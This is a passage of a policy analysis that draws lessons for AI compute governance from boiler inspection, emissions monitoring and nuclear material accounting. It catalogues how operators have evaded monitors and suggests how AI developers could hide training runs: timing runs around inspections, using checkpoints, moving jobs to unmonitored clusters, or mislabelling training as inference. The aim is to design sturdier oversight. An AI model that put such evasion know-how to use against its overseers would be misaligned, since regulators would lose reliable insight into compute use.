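Two publications from 2026 draw nearly opposite lessons from this history. Lindsey, a law student writing in the *Washington University Law Review*, uses it to criticise SB 1047, the vetoed California bill, for leaving too many details to later decisions. He argues that the failure of the 1838 law shows the need for precise rules written with technical knowledge, and that the Act of 1871 shows the value of a central regulator. He also wants AI law to cover both the development and use of models, as steamboat law came to cover crews and passengers as well as boilers.

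Frazier argues in *America's Forgotten Secret to Innovation*, a policy brief for the James Madison Institute, that the United States prospered by trying new technologies first. He thinks governments should let a technology spread, respond to proven harms with easily revised rules, and extend only the rules that work. He recommends giving rules expiry dates and agreed measures of success. In his view, the Act of 1838 failed partly because Congress treated it as final rather than as an experiment.

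The regression results fit Lindsey's main point, since the vague law had no detectable effect and a large improvement followed the detailed one. But he relies on famous disasters and does not mention that the explosion rate was already falling. He also presents the Act of 1852 as a hasty response to the wreck of the *Henry Clay* 33 days earlier, whereas Bernhardt shows that Congress had been consulting working engineers about a new law since 1850. The data end in 1860, too early to test his claims about the Act of 1871. The detailed rules he calls for can also commit a regulator to a poor device, as the safety guard shows.

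Frazier can point to the long decline as evidence that an industry may become safer without effective federal rules. However, two of his claims conflict with the study by Langlois and colleagues, which he cites. He says Congress targeted engineers instead of boilers in 1838, but the Act required boiler inspections. He also says the Franklin Institute's research did not reach Congress. The research did influence the Act, but it did not reach the people who ran the boats.

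Waiting also did harm. By the study's figures, about 1,560 people died in boiler explosions on the western rivers between 1839 and 1852, while the weak law was in force. Frazier accepts that people died because of the delay but calls the results of a different policy "unknowable". The projection for 1853 to 1860 is at least a rough estimate of what a stronger law could achieve. His advice to revise laws quickly is easier to support than his advice to wait, since Congress had good evidence that the Act of 1838 was failing long before Congress acted.

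The comparison with AI is weakest on how often accidents happen and how easily they can be studied. Boilers exploded on the western rivers about 14 times a year between 1848 and 1852. The explosions were obvious, the victims were easy to identify, and the wreckage often held some evidence of the cause. Waiting for proven harm before regulating is at least workable under those conditions. Frontier training runs are few, and their methods change from year to year. A dangerous model might cause no visible harm until someone had copied or misused it, and the first serious accident could be far worse than a boiler explosion. The lack of accidents would also make it hard for supporters of early rules to show that an expensive mandate had prevented anything.

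AI inspectors also have no equivalent of the pressure test, which put a boiler under the kind of stress that makes boilers fail. A count of training compute measures the size of a run, and a behavioural test can miss abilities or tendencies that the model does not show.

When the historian Louis Hunter wrote about steamboats in 1949, he could not tell how dangerous they had been, because nobody had recorded how many people travelled on them or how far. Other historians did not produce usable estimates until the 1970s. Reports of AI incidents will be just as hard to interpret if regulators do not know how many large runs took place and how much work AI agents did. Even a modest logging mandate could supply those figures, which would help both sides judge whether stricter rules were needed or had worked.

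## Boilers on land: insurers, a technical code and commissioned inspectors

The steamboat Acts did not cover the boilers in factories, mills and hotels. Private associations and insurers did most of the early inspection on land, first in Britain and then in the United States. American states later made inspection compulsory, but they kept the insurers' inspectors and adopted a technical code that engineers had written.

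### Why Britain did without state inspectors

British boiler explosions killed 209 people in the 1840s, 486 in the 1850s and 710 in the 1860s, according to Bartrip's *The State and the Steam-Boiler in Nineteenth-Century Britain*. Better records and more boilers explain part of the increase, but deaths rose faster than the estimated steam power in use. From 1863 to 1868, boilers killed 390 people, while railway accidents killed 244 passengers. Many owners did not understand their boilers or hired people who did not. One factory inspector knew of a 12-year-old boy in sole charge of boilers beneath four storeys of workers.

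Britain already had government inspectors for factories and mines, but they had no authority over boilers. The only official inquiry into a boiler explosion was a coroner's inquest, held only if someone had died. Juries rarely understood the engineering and almost always returned a verdict of accidental death. Coroners often could not pay an expert witness, and two government departments each argued that boilers were the other's responsibility.

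In 1855 the engineer William Fairbairn founded an association of steam users in Manchester. It invited 635 firms and began with 271 members, who paid £2 to join and 30 shillings a year for each boiler. Its inspectors examined boilers regularly and wrote reports, but they could only advise. Fairbairn wanted to prevent explosions and to remove "any pretence for Government inspection".

The association lost no money if a boiler it had inspected exploded. This dissatisfied some steam users, and from 1859 new companies offered inspection and insurance together. The association argued that insurance would make owners careless, but it lost so much business that in 1864 it accepted financial liability too. But owners often bought a small policy, perhaps for £100, to get cheap inspections, and an insurer with so little at risk sometimes did not bother to inspect.

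A bill for compulsory inspection reached Parliament in 1869 but failed, probably because the private inspection bodies lobbied against it. A parliamentary committee, whose chairman helped to run the Manchester association, then studied the question and rejected compulsory inspection in 1871. The committee thought that preventable explosions were too rare to justify it, and that owners might feel less responsible for safety once an official had approved their boilers. It preferred to make the owner of an exploded boiler prove that the accident was beyond his control. In 1882 Parliament passed a weak law that required owners to report explosions and allowed the Board of Trade to investigate them. The law did not provide for inspections or the licences for boiler attendants that trade unions wanted.

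Bartrip concludes that no influential group consistently wanted state inspectors, that officials did not want the extra work, and that the private associations almost certainly delayed government action. But the associations covered fewer than 20,000 of Britain's 100,000 to 200,000 boilers in 1870. Their customers were probably the more careful owners, so the good record of inspected boilers is weak evidence that inspection made them safer. For the same reason, a good record among AI developers that invite outside assessors would be weak evidence that the assessments made them safer.

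Private inspectors could not shut down a dangerous boiler. An insurer could refuse to renew the policy, but some owners kept using rejected boilers, occasionally with disastrous results. Many owners would not stop production for an internal examination, so the inspector saw only the outside of the boiler.

Deaths from boiler explosions fell from 71 a year in the 1860s to an average of 51 a year in the four years before the 1882 Act and 31 a year in the four years from 1882. These figures cannot show how much private inspection contributed, because manufacturers were also replacing wrought iron with steel and improving their riveting, and an 1880 law had made employers liable for more workplace injuries.

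### Insurance and inspection at Hartford

The Hartford Steam Boiler Inspection and Insurance Company, founded in Connecticut in 1866, tied inspection more closely to money by insuring only boilers in good repair and paying for the damage if one later failed. An inspector's mistake could therefore cost the company money, and an owner who ignored the inspector could lose the insurance.

Scientific American's *Steam Boiler Inspection and Insurance* reprinted the company's figures for February 1869. Its inspectors found 22 overloaded safety valves and 14 faulty pressure gauges that month, with eight of the gauges dangerously wrong. One inspector tapped a corroded plate with a hammer and broke a hole through it. The company complained that state and city laws required only a water-pressure test, which could miss internal corrosion and scale. It had a commercial interest in criticising official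 inspections, but the broken plate showed what an internal examination could find.

The January 1890 issue of *The Locomotive*, published by the Hartford Steam Boiler Inspection and Insurance Company, gives figures for one month in 1889. *A Century as a Jurisdiction*, a history by Cook, a California boiler official, gives the company's totals for 1920.

| Period | Boilers examined | Defects | Dangerous defects | Boilers rejected | Dangerous defects per 100 boilers | Rejected per 1,000 boilers |
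|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| February 1869 | 332 | 226 | 26 | 4 | 7.8 | 12 |
| November 1889 | 9,204 | 8,746 | 681 | 36 | 7.4 | 3.9 |
| 1920 | 393,900 (internal inspections) | 212,739 | 23,063 | 1,139 | 5.9 | 2.9 |

Inspectors were still finding many dangerous defects after half a century, so regular visits remained useful. The share of boilers they rejected fell by about three quarters, but this may not mean that American boilers in general had improved, because Hartford chose which boilers to insure and the three counts may be based on different definitions of an examination. Estimating how many explosions were prevented would also require a comparison with uninsured boilers, which these figures don't include.

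Hartford counted explosions nationwide, not just among its customers. In 1880 it recorded 170, which killed 259 people and injured 555, according to Scientific American's *Steam Boilers Are Exploding Everywhere*. Sawmills and other woodworking plants had 47. For the early 1900s, Cook gives 300 to 400 violent explosions and 400 to 500 deaths a year.

These figures contradict a much larger one on the website of the National Board of Boiler and Pressure Vessel Inspectors, which certifies American inspectors. In *Inspection, What Better Place to Begin* (Nichols, 1998), an interviewer puts deaths in the early twentieth century at "some 50,000 per year" without giving a source. That figure is probably about 100 times too high. At 400 explosions a year, it would require an average of 125 deaths per explosion, about twice as many as in the worst-known factory explosion of the period, at Brockton.

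### From Brockton to a national code

On 20 March 1905 a boiler exploded at the R. B. Grover shoe factory in Brockton, Massachusetts. Part of the building collapsed and caught fire, killing 58 people and injuring 117. Hartford had insured the boiler, and its magazine published a detailed account the following month. That account is transcribed online as *The Brockton Boiler Explosion* (2010).

Inspectors had examined the boiler since it was built in 1891. The last inspector looked inside on 28 December 1904, found no defects and declared it safe. According to the New England Historical Society, the factory normally relied on a newer boiler but had shut it down for maintenance. City of Brockton's *The Grover Disaster* (2018) attributes the explosion to an overworked boiler, but Hartford's records indicate that the older boiler had been idle from the December inspection until the day before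 it exploded.

The probable cause was a crack in a lap joint, where one plate overlapped another and rivets held them together. Such a crack started between the two plates, where nobody could see it, and could weaken a long stretch of the joint before any steam leaked out. The insurers' experts testified at the inquest that no known test could reveal such cracks. Hartford had an obvious interest in arguing that its inspector could not have found this one, but two state inspectors agreed with the experts. The district attorney blamed the design.

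If inspectors cannot find a defect in a finished boiler, the rules have to address how manufacturers build it. A steam enthusiast replying to the transcription argued that lap joints cracked because manufacturers punched the rivet holes, which hardened the surrounding metal. He thought American engineers turned against lap joints altogether because an inspector could see the type of joint but not how the holes were made. This is one hobbyist's interpretation, but it illustrates why a rule may target a visible feature instead of the cause of failure.

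A second factory boiler exploded at Lynn, Massachusetts, in December 1906. A month later, the governor raised boiler safety in his address to the legislature (Austin, 2012, *The Lynn Boiler Explosion Dec. 6, 1906*). The Massachusetts Senate's *An Act To Provide For Better Protection Of Stationary Boilers Against Explosion* followed in 1907. The state also created a Board of Boiler Rules that year, which wrote the first state boiler code. Ohio, Michigan and other states then wrote their own codes, so manufacturers had to meet different requirements in each state.

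The American Society of Mechanical Engineers (ASME) produced a common boiler code, the 1914 edition, which states could adopt by reference or copy into their own rules. California did so from January 1917, after committees of manufacturers, boiler owners, insurers and unions had spent two years advising on its safety orders. Western manufacturers had feared losing the market to eastern firms, but Cook reports that California's largest manufacturer built more boilers in the next three years than in the previous ten, and at 30% lower cost. Wartime demand may have helped, but the code evidently did not ruin the local industry.

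States let owners keep old boilers that did not meet the new code but often required a larger factor of safety, which is the calculated bursting pressure divided by the highest permitted working pressure. For boilers with a calculated bursting pressure of 600 pounds per square inch, Massachusetts in 1919 allowed a new one to run at 120 pounds, a lap-joint boiler more than 20 years old at 100, and a second-hand lap-joint boiler at 75. A similar rule for AI could let companies keep older chips that lack security features but require more frequent inspections or allow less computing on them.

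### The National Board and the modern chain

Officials from eight states, one county and six cities were the first members of the National Board in 1919. With a common examination, a state could accept an inspector who had qualified elsewhere without setting its own test. By 1925 California required a score of 75% on the common examination. The state's own earlier examination had covered how to build, install, operate, maintain and repair boilers.

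The National Board now gives inspectors separate commissions, or professional certificates, for equipment in service and for repairs. It also publishes the inspection code that most American states have adopted. Its register of boilers and other pressure vessels (closed containers that hold gas or liquid under pressure) contained about 34.9 million vessels by March 2022, according to *Pressure Vessel Explosion at Loy-Lange Box Company* (2022), a report by the US Chemical Safety and Hazard Investigation Board (CSB). The CSB is a federal agency that investigates industrial accidents but does not regulate.

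The modern system follows a vessel from design to operation. For large steam boilers in Massachusetts, Massachusetts Board of Boiler Rules' *522 CMR 2.00* sets out the steps after manufacture:

1. The ASME code sets the design rules, including the minimum thickness of the metal for a given pressure.
2. An inspector from an independent agency checks the manufacturer's work and witnesses the final pressure test.
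3. The manufacturer stamps the vessel, records its design limits on a standard form and registers it with the National Board.
4. The owner applies to the state for inspection before installing the boiler, and a state inspector carries out the first one.
5. A state or insurance inspector examines the inside and outside every year. The external examination takes place under pressure, within six months of the internal one.
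6. The state issues a certificate naming the insurer, the highest permitted pressure and the date of inspection. The owner posts it near the boiler, and an inspector who finds the boiler dangerous takes it down. The boiler then cannot run until the state issues a new one.

Inspection intervals vary by state and type of equipment. For pressure vessels, the National Board's code recommends an external inspection at least every five years and an internal one at least every ten, or sooner if the vessel has little service life left. Missouri requires an external inspection every two years but leaves internal inspections to the inspector's judgement.

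Massachusetts also requires the licensed attendant to sign a logbook at the start of each shift and the engineer in charge to review it daily. Remote monitoring systems must track at least steam pressure and water level and include a remote shutdown switch. Any switch that bypasses a safety control must work only while the attendant holds it.

States, cities, insurers and independent agencies all employ inspectors. Private inspectors face a conflict of interest because the businesses they inspect often pay for their services. Massachusetts reduces the risk by using a state inspector first and requiring insurers to send the state a report within 14 days of each inspection. An insurer that cancels or refuses cover must immediately tell the state why, so an owner cannot quietly switch to a more lenient insurer. Before the National Board authorises a repair company, a team that may include state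 and board representatives audits the company's work. These safeguards make it harder for one lenient inspector to hide a problem, but a state has to read the reports and act on them.

### The Loy-Lange explosion

St. Louis was one of the National Board's first members, but in 2017 the city's inspectors did not need National Board commissions. Missouri let cities replace state boiler rules with their own. The St. Louis rules required yearly inspections "as thorough as circumstances permit" but adopted no technical standard for them.

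On 3 April 2017 a steel tank exploded at the Loy-Lange Box Company, which made cardboard. The tank was 17.5 feet long and held water for the steam system at about 330°F and 100 pounds per square inch. When its bottom broke away, the pressure dropped and the water boiled almost instantly. The explosion killed one employee and launched the tank out of the building. The tank flew for about ten seconds, then crashed through the roof of a laundry business 520 feet away, killing three people.

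Oxygen in the water had corroded the steel. The tank's bottom needed to be at least 0.22 inches thick, but CSB investigators measured only 0.012 inches at the thinnest point. Loy-Lange had plenty of warning, including from instruments and logs, but nobody corrected the problem. In 2004 a contractor recommended three times that the tank be inspected, and in 2012 the bottom leaked. Of 88 records of contractors' water tests over about 17 years, 48 showed too little of the chemical that removes oxygen.

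After the 2012 leak, a company with National Board authorisation cut out the middle of the tank's bottom and welded in a new plate. Workers judged the thickness of the remaining metal by eye and with a tape measure. They probably left a ring of steel only about 0.10 inches thick in places, less than half the required minimum. An inspector from an independent agency watched only the final pressure test, at 110 pounds per square inch, and approved the repair. The tank passed because the thin steel could still hold that pressure. The steel kept corroding for more than four years, and the tank was leaking again on the Friday before the explosion.

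City inspectors had never examined the tank. Loy-Lange had not registered it in 1997, so the city did not know it existed. The law required annual inspections of the site's steam generators, but inspectors visited them only four times in the next 20 years. The tank stood beside one of the generators, and the CSB concluded that more regular visits could have revealed it. The insurer, FM Global, had 186 inspectors with National Board certification but did not inspect the site. It cited the city's rules as the reason, but the CSB found that those rules did not prohibit FM Global from inspecting.

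City staff had given boilers a low priority because the law already required licensed engineers to run them. Loy-Lange relied on those engineers and expected them to follow the advice of outside contractors. Each party assumed that another was managing the danger, which gives some support to the Victorian objection that inspection weakens an owner's sense of responsibility. But less inspection would hardly have helped, because the CSB found that a proper internal examination or thickness measurement could have revealed the corrosion.

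The CSB mainly blamed Loy-Lange's practices and the faulty repair. It recommended that St. Louis adopt a national inspection standard and require commissioned inspectors for pressure vessels, and that the National Board specify more closely what repair inspectors must check. The city had already allowed private inspectors in 2018, but by 2022 its own staff inspected only on request. The city had 794 boilers and vessels on its register and recorded 590 inspections between July 2018 and April 2022. Inspecting all 794 annually would have required almost 3,000 inspections over that period, although the pandemic interrupted the work.

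One explosion cannot show how well the national system works, particularly since St. Louis had opted out of part of it. There is also no statistical study of boilers on land like the one by Langlois and colleagues on steamboats. Better materials, inspection, insurance and the common code all arrived over several decades, so we cannot credit the fall in deaths to any one of them.

### What AI regulators could copy

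Registration is the easiest part to copy, since Executive Order 14110, now rescinded, required companies to report their largest clusters. Loy-Lange's unregistered tank shows why owners should not be the only ones reporting. Chip sellers, builders and electricity companies could report large installations too, much as Massachusetts insurers report cancelled policies. Inspectors visiting a registered cluster could also look for undeclared clusters at the same site.

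Inspectors who witnessed an installation could see the equipment before the operator closed it up and started using it. They could check how the operator had connected meters and network taps, and carry out the first control tests of the kind Kimpson recommends. They should also examine the equipment itself after major changes, because the inspector of the Loy-Lange repair watched the final test but missed the defect. Copies of the logs should leave the site promptly. Loy-Lange kept its handwritten logbook in the room that exploded, and investigators never recovered it.

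An operating certificate would give the inspector real power. A cluster above a certain size could run only with a current certificate, and a regulator could suspend the certificate if monitoring failed or the operator refused access. British insurers lacked this power and could only withdraw cover. But suspending a certificate for a whole data centre could disrupt many innocent customers, so an AI certificate might need to cover training separately from inference.

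AI has no equivalent of the boiler code's technical limits. A boiler inspector can measure steel 0.10 inches thick, compare it with a minimum of 0.22 and reject the vessel. Nobody can derive a similar safety limit from a FLOP count. A code could still set requirements for the monitoring equipment, such as how often a meter must take readings and how many known training runs it must detect. It could specify reliable instruments long before researchers agree on what makes a model safe. Regulators would also have to decide who may certify the inspectors.

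Insurers lack the loss data they would need to take on Hartford's role. Hartford could learn from thousands of similar boilers and more than a hundred explosions a year, whereas frontier training runs are few. Suppose insurers had seen 100 runs without a catastrophe. By the rule used earlier for false alarms, the chance of a catastrophe could still be as high as 3% per run. If a catastrophe could cause a $10 billion loss, the expected loss per run would be anywhere from almost nothing to $300 million, too wide a range for insurers to set a useful premium.

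If an AI company bought little cover, its insurer might have as little reason to inspect as the British companies that sold £100 boiler policies. Much of the harm from a dangerous model would also fall on outsiders, like the three people killed in the laundry, and the premium for a policy that covered only the company's own losses would not reflect that harm. Lawmakers could require more cover and make developers liable for harm to others, but insurers might refuse to sell policies against losses that could bankrupt them.

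## Continuous monitors on smokestacks and accounting for nuclear material

Boiler inspection relies on visits that can be a year or more apart. Two other kinds of regulation rely mainly on records that operators produce continuously. American power plants measure the pollution in their smokestacks every hour, and nuclear facilities keep detailed accounts of their uranium and plutonium. Inspectors still visit both, but mainly to check the instruments and the accounts.

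### Hourly measurement at power plants

The Acid Rain Program, which began in 1990, limits sulphur dioxide emissions from American fossil-fuel power plants. The government issues a fixed number of tradable allowances, each permitting one ton of emissions. At the end of the year, a plant must hold an allowance for every ton it emitted. An owner that falls short pays a penalty and gives up some of its future allowances. Because each ton costs money, the program needs a reliable emissions figure for every hour a plant runs. The Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) set out how to produce that figure in a 1993 regulation known as Part 75. Other trading programs have since adopted it, according to EPA's *Part 75 Emissions Monitoring Technical Questions and Answers* (2025).

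EPA's *Plain English Guide to the Part 75 Rule* (2009) describes the equipment. At a coal plant, one instrument measures the concentration of sulphur dioxide in the gas and another measures how fast the gas flows up the stack. A computer records at least one valid reading every 15 minutes, averages the readings for each hour and calculates

**hourly emissions = concentration × gas flow × a conversion factor**

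Plants that burn oil or gas may instead measure their fuel and analyse samples of it, and those with very low emissions can use standard values. An AI mandate could similarly require instruments for the largest clusters and accept billing records for the rest.

A monitor's data normally count only after the monitor has passed certification tests, and regulators then have 120 days to review the application. The plant then tests the monitor every day with two gases of known concentration, one at or near zero. In this test, a sulphur dioxide monitor may be wrong by up to 5% of its span, which is roughly the top of its scale. Every quarter, the monitor must also read three known concentrations correctly. Software checks the ratio of gas flow to electricity generated, because a change can reveal a faulty flow monitor without a site visit.

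Once or twice a year, testers measure the gas with an EPA reference method while the monitor is running and compare the results. A monitor that comes within 7.5% of the reference needs only one such test a year, so owners save money by keeping monitors accurate. If a monitor fails a test, or the plant misses the deadline for one, its later readings do not count until it passes. A plant that replaces an analyser must certify the system again.

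These tests depend on accurately labelled gases and competent testers. A mislabelled gas would make a monitor's readings consistently wrong while it passed every daily check, much as a faulty reference recording kept Kimpson's GPU monitor from raising alarms. EPA's *Protocol Gas Verification Program and Minimum Competency Requirements for Air Emission Testing* (2011) therefore set rules for checking the gases and for testers' competence.

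Each plant names a representative who is responsible for the accuracy of the data. Every quarter, the plant sends the hourly readings and test results to the EPA electronically, after a program has checked them for errors.

### The price of a missing hour

Monitors break down, and an owner might switch one off to hide high emissions. Part 75 therefore requires a figure for every operating hour, whether or not the monitor worked. The rules for filling gaps are in *Missing Data Substitution Procedures* in the eCFR, the online edition of US federal regulations. For sulphur dioxide, the substitute figure depends on the length of the gap and the share of the previous 8,760 operating hours (a full year of operation) that have valid data.

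| Share of hours with valid data | Length of gap | Concentration the plant must report |
|---|---|---|
| 95% or more | Up to 24 hours | Average of the hours just before and after the gap |
| 95% or more | Over 24 hours | That average, or the 90th percentile of the last 720 valid hours, whichever is higher |
| 90 to 95% | Up to 8 hours | Average of the hours just before and after the gap |
| 90 to 95% | Over 8 hours | That average, or the 95th percentile of the last 720 valid hours, whichever is higher |
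| 80 to 90% | Any | Highest value in the last 720 valid hours |
| Below 80% | Any | Highest concentration the plant could potentially produce |

Plants with pollution controls may report lower values if they can show that the controls were working.

Suppose a plant normally emits one ton an hour, has recently peaked at two, and could emit four. A 20-hour gap in its data would use up about 20 allowances if its monitor had been reliable, 40 if valid data had fallen below 90%, and 80 if they had fallen below 80%. Each gap also lowers the share of valid data for the next year of operation, which makes later gaps use up more allowances. The owner therefore has a financial reason to repair a monitor quickly, and perhaps to buy a spare. According to the EPA's guide, a plant without a backup may save money at first but lose allowances later.

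The rule also spares the regulator the difficult task of proving whether the monitor failed by accident or someone switched it off, because the plant pays either way. Cankaya's design for monitoring data centres has no such automatic response to a failed check.

A plant can lack data for 5% of its hours, or 438 hours in a full year of operation, and stay in the most lenient tier. An owner that expected high emissions one afternoon could therefore disable the monitor and report the average of the cleaner hours on either side. This would be illegal but hard to prove. *What's Missing in Environmental (Self-)Monitoring* (Mu, Rubin and Zou, 2021) looked for suspiciously timed shutdowns at more than 1,300 American air-quality monitors and found clusters of them in 14 metropolitan areas. Those monitors measure outdoor air, so the study does not test Part 75, but it suggests that some gaps in monitoring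 records are deliberate.

### Pollution on days without monitoring

An operator that knows when measurements will happen can evade them without disabling any equipment. American counties must meet limits on fine particles in outdoor air, but many monitoring sites measure these particles only one day in six, on dates that the EPA publishes a year ahead. Zou (2021), in *Unwatched Pollution*, used satellite readings to compare the air on monitored and unmonitored days at 1,193 such sites from 2001 to 2013.

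Particle pollution was 1.6% higher on unmonitored days. The gap exceeded 7% in counties whose readings had been above the annual limit the previous month, and it disappeared in counties where the air had recently been clean. Sites that measured every day showed no gap. When the EPA's network retired a site, the gap there closed, mainly because the air became dirtier on days the site would have measured. Weather and weekly routines cannot easily explain a gap that follows a six-day monitoring schedule and closes when monitoring ends.

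Zou also found that cities were about 10% more likely to issue warnings urging residents to pollute less on monitored days, so some of the response probably came from local governments, which faced sanctions if their county broke the limit. Measuring every sixth day cost about $21,000 a year per site, compared with $41,000 for daily measurement. Measuring every third day shrank the gap to less than 0.3%, too small to distinguish from zero, although Zou saw signs that some areas still exploited that schedule.

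A developer could exploit a predictable inspection in the same way, by pausing a forbidden run and resuming it from a checkpoint the next day. The 1.6% average would be a poor guide to the size of the problem, because one company can reschedule a job more easily than a whole county can change its behaviour. Random timing, which Shavit's snapshots use, or continuous measurement would remove the opportunity.

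### Monitors compared with satellites in China

China's experience shows that even continuous measurement can fail when the operator controls the instrument. In July 2014 the country lowered its sulphur dioxide limit for existing coal plants from 400 milligrams per cubic metre of gas to 200 in most regions and 50 in the most polluted and populous ones. Karplus, Zhang and Almond (2018), in *Quantifying coal power plant responses to tighter SO2 emissions standards in China*, collected stack readings from 256 plants in four provinces. They compared the readings from 35 relatively isolated plants with satellite measurements of the air within 35 kilometres.

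In the regions with the milder limit, the plants' readings fell by about 28% (32.5 log points) and the satellite readings by about 19% (20.8 log points). The satellite also picked up sulphur dioxide from other sources, so a smaller fall was to be expected. In the regions with the strictest limit, the plants reported a fall of about 40% (51 log points), but the satellite detected essentially no change.

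The result for the strict regions is based on few plants, and the satellite estimate has a margin of error of plus or minus about 20 log points. But if the satellite had captured the same share of the decline as it did elsewhere, it would have shown a fall of about 33 log points, well outside that margin. Karplus and colleagues also found that plants in the strict regions often reported much better compliance after gaps in their data, averaging 19 days.

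The researchers suspect that some managers falsified or omitted readings. Another explanation they offer is that plants shifted production to dirtier, unmonitored units on the same site. An AI company could similarly move a job to an unmonitored cluster. Manipulation was far from universal, since nearly half the plants in the strict regions still had not met the new limit in June 2016. But plants had an incentive to falsify data, because the penalties for doing so had historically been lower than those for exceeding the limit.

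A separate Chinese reform, introduced city by city from 2012, automated the collection and reporting of outdoor air readings. Before then, local environmental bureaus collected the readings and sent them to the central government without any outside check, although the central government judged local officials partly by the results. *Can Technology Solve the Principal-Agent Problem* (Greenstone, He and colleagues, 2022) compared readings from 654 stations just before and just after the change. Reported PM10 (particles up to 10 micrometres across) rose immediately by 35% and stayed higher.

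Satellite readings showed no jump in pollution, so the air had not become dirtier. Greenstone and colleagues point out that the instruments for PM10 had not changed either. The new system sent their readings to the central government in real time and automatically compared neighbouring stations. It also required 20 hours of data for a daily average instead of 12, which made it harder to leave out hours of high pollution. Of the 74 cities that the researchers could assess separately, 33 had clearly under-reported their pollution before the new system.

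For AI hardware, this suggests that a protected route for the data may matter more than a better sensor. If an operator had to send a GPU's counter readings, or cryptographic commitments to them, as the hardware produced them, an operator who wanted to falsify the readings would have to do so immediately, before knowing what an inspector would ask.

Automated monitoring can still be open to influence. *Strategic Capture of Monitors* studies Chinese cities that gave contracts to the companies assigned to run their monitoring stations, and finds a clear drop in air pollution around the signing of those contracts. A regulator that hired a contractor to maintain sensors in data centres would need to know what other business the contractor did with the operator.

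### The material balance

The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) checks whether states divert nuclear material from peaceful use. Accounting, with verification on site, remains at the core of that work, according to the IAEA (2014). States declare what they hold in an initial report and then report every change. IAEA's *Nuclear Material Accounting Handbook* also lists a material balance report, which a state files with a list of the stock on hand. DOE's *Material Unaccounted For*, a glossary entry from the US Department of Energy, gives the central formula, which in plain words is

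**material unaccounted for = opening stock + receipts − shipments − closing stock**

If a plant starts with 500 kilograms, receives 120 and ships 100, it should have 520. If it then measures 517, three kilograms are unaccounted for.

The meaning of those three kilograms depends on the form of the material. An inspector can count fuel rods, so the difference between the records and the count should be zero, and any other figure points to a mistake or diversion. Powders and liquids can never be measured perfectly, and some may stick to pipes and tanks, so there will usually be a difference even when nothing has been diverted. The inspector has to decide whether it is larger than measurement error can explain.

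In a large plant this is a serious weakness. The IAEA treats eight kilograms of plutonium as a significant quantity, roughly the amount at which it can no longer rule out that someone could make a bomb. Suppose a plant processes 8,000 kilograms a year and the standard error of its balance is 1%, or 80 kilograms. To keep false alarms to 5%, the inspector should act only on a difference above about 132 kilograms. A diversion would have to reach about 263 kilograms, or more than 30 significant quantities, before the inspector had a 95% chance of detecting it.

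Inspectors supplement measurements with seals and cameras. An intact seal shows that nobody has opened a container since the last measurement, so the inspector does not have to measure its contents again. Cameras record movements between visits. These tools do not measure quantities, but they limit where material could have gone missing.

The timing of inspections depends on how fast a state could make a weapon. FDD (2017), a report from an American think tank, distinguishes two goals. One is to confirm that no significant quantity has gone missing over the balance period, usually a year. The other is to catch an abrupt diversion through more frequent checks. The IAEA aims to detect the diversion of separated plutonium within a month, of plutonium in spent fuel within three months, and of low-enriched uranium within a year.

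*Adequacy of IAEA's Safeguards for Achieving Timely Detection* quotes the principle behind these intervals: detection should take about as long as converting the material into weapon parts, assuming the state has already prepared everything else. Plutonium metal does not fit this principle well, because the IAEA estimates that a state could convert it in seven to ten days, much less than the one-month detection interval.

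### A balance for GPU-hours

A regulator could draw up a similar balance for the time of AI chips. The following example is purely an illustration. A data centre has 100,000 GPUs, and the balance covers 30 days, or 720 hours:

100,000 × 720 = 72 million GPU-hours available.

The operator declares 68 million, including training, inference, idle time and repairs. The other 4 million have no explanation. At 10¹⁵ FLOP per second and 40% utilisation, they could hold

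4,000,000 × 3,600 × 10¹⁵ × 0.4 ≈ 5.8 × 10²⁴ FLOP.

That is more than half the European threshold of 10²⁵ operations, and about what 5,600 GPUs would do running all month. A hidden run at this pace would pass 10²⁵ operations in 52 days and 10²⁶ in about 17 months.

The supply side of this balance is easier to establish than a plutonium stock, because inspectors could count GPUs, which are separate items with serial numbers. Chips that arrived or left during the month would count for the hours they were installed. The declared hours would come from the operator's scheduling software. Even an honest operator would probably have some unexplained hours, since components often fail and records may disagree about when a server returned to service. Trials at cooperative companies would have to measure how many unexplained hours honest operators have.

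### How much a rule could tolerate

The acceptable gap depends on the size of the run the regulator wants to rule out. At 40% utilisation, 10²⁵ FLOP takes about 6.9 million GPU-hours, and 10²⁶ takes ten times as many. The table shows the share of a cluster's time that a hidden run of each size would need.

| GPUs | Period | Share needed for 10²⁵ FLOP | Share needed for 10²⁶ FLOP |
|---|---|---|---|
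| 100,000 | 30 days | 9.6% | 96% |
| 100,000 | One year | 0.8% | 7.9% |
| 1,000,000 | One year | 0.08% | 0.8% |

A monthly tolerance of 5% could hide a run of 10²⁵ FLOP if the developer spread it over several months. No single month's gap could hold the whole run, but the developer could save a checkpoint and continue the next month. Over a year, 5% of the time of 100,000 GPUs could provide about 6.3 × 10²⁵ FLOP. The regulator would therefore have to add up the gaps, and should be suspicious if they were always in the same direction, since honest errors in the records should partly cancel. Bigger clusters need tighter limits, just as bigger plutonium plants do. A developer whose software reached 60% utilisation could hide the same run in only two thirds of the share in the table.

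A missing-data rule that treated every unexplained GPU-hour as training at high utilisation could give operators a reason to keep the gap small. At 60% utilisation, the 4 million hours in the example would add 8.6 × 10²⁴ FLOP to the operator's declared total. But this would have little effect on a developer whose declared runs were already far above the legal threshold. Part 75 works because plants must surrender an allowance for each additional ton, whereas a developer that has crossed a compute threshold faces no further obligation for additional compute. Unless the law also capped total training compute, the regulator would need another penalty, such as a fee for each unexplained hour or an immediate inspection when records covered less than 95% of the time (they cover 94.4% in the example).

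The rule should also be stricter than Part 75 about short gaps in monitoring. A power plant's operator can hide only the pollution emitted while the monitor is off, but a developer can advance the same training run a little in each of hundreds of short gaps.

Monthly accounts would still be too slow for the most blatant violation, a forbidden run on all 100,000 GPUs, which would reach 10²⁵ FLOP in less than three days. Under the IAEA's principle, the regulator would need daily checks for large undeclared jobs as well as monthly accounts for small ones.

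### No stock to recount

Accounting for computation differs from accounting for nuclear material because used GPU-hours leave no stock to measure at the end of the period. An inspector who doubts a plutonium balance can weigh the material again, but recounting chips shows only that they are still there. If nobody recorded what the chips were running, no later inspection can fully recover it, although checkpoints and electricity records may give partial clues. An AI regulator would therefore depend much more than a nuclear inspector on logs that the operator could not change afterwards.

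A nuclear balance can also show that material is missing without showing how it was used. In a data centre, the main question is how the computing time was used. If an operator declared a forbidden training run as inference, the balance would show no gap. To catch this, the verifier would have to test the declared jobs, for example by re-running some of them. Even with such tests, Kimpson and colleagues could not rule out hidden use of 6% of capacity. If that share held for the whole cluster, about 4.3 million GPU-hours a month could stay hidden, slightly more than the unexplained time in the example.

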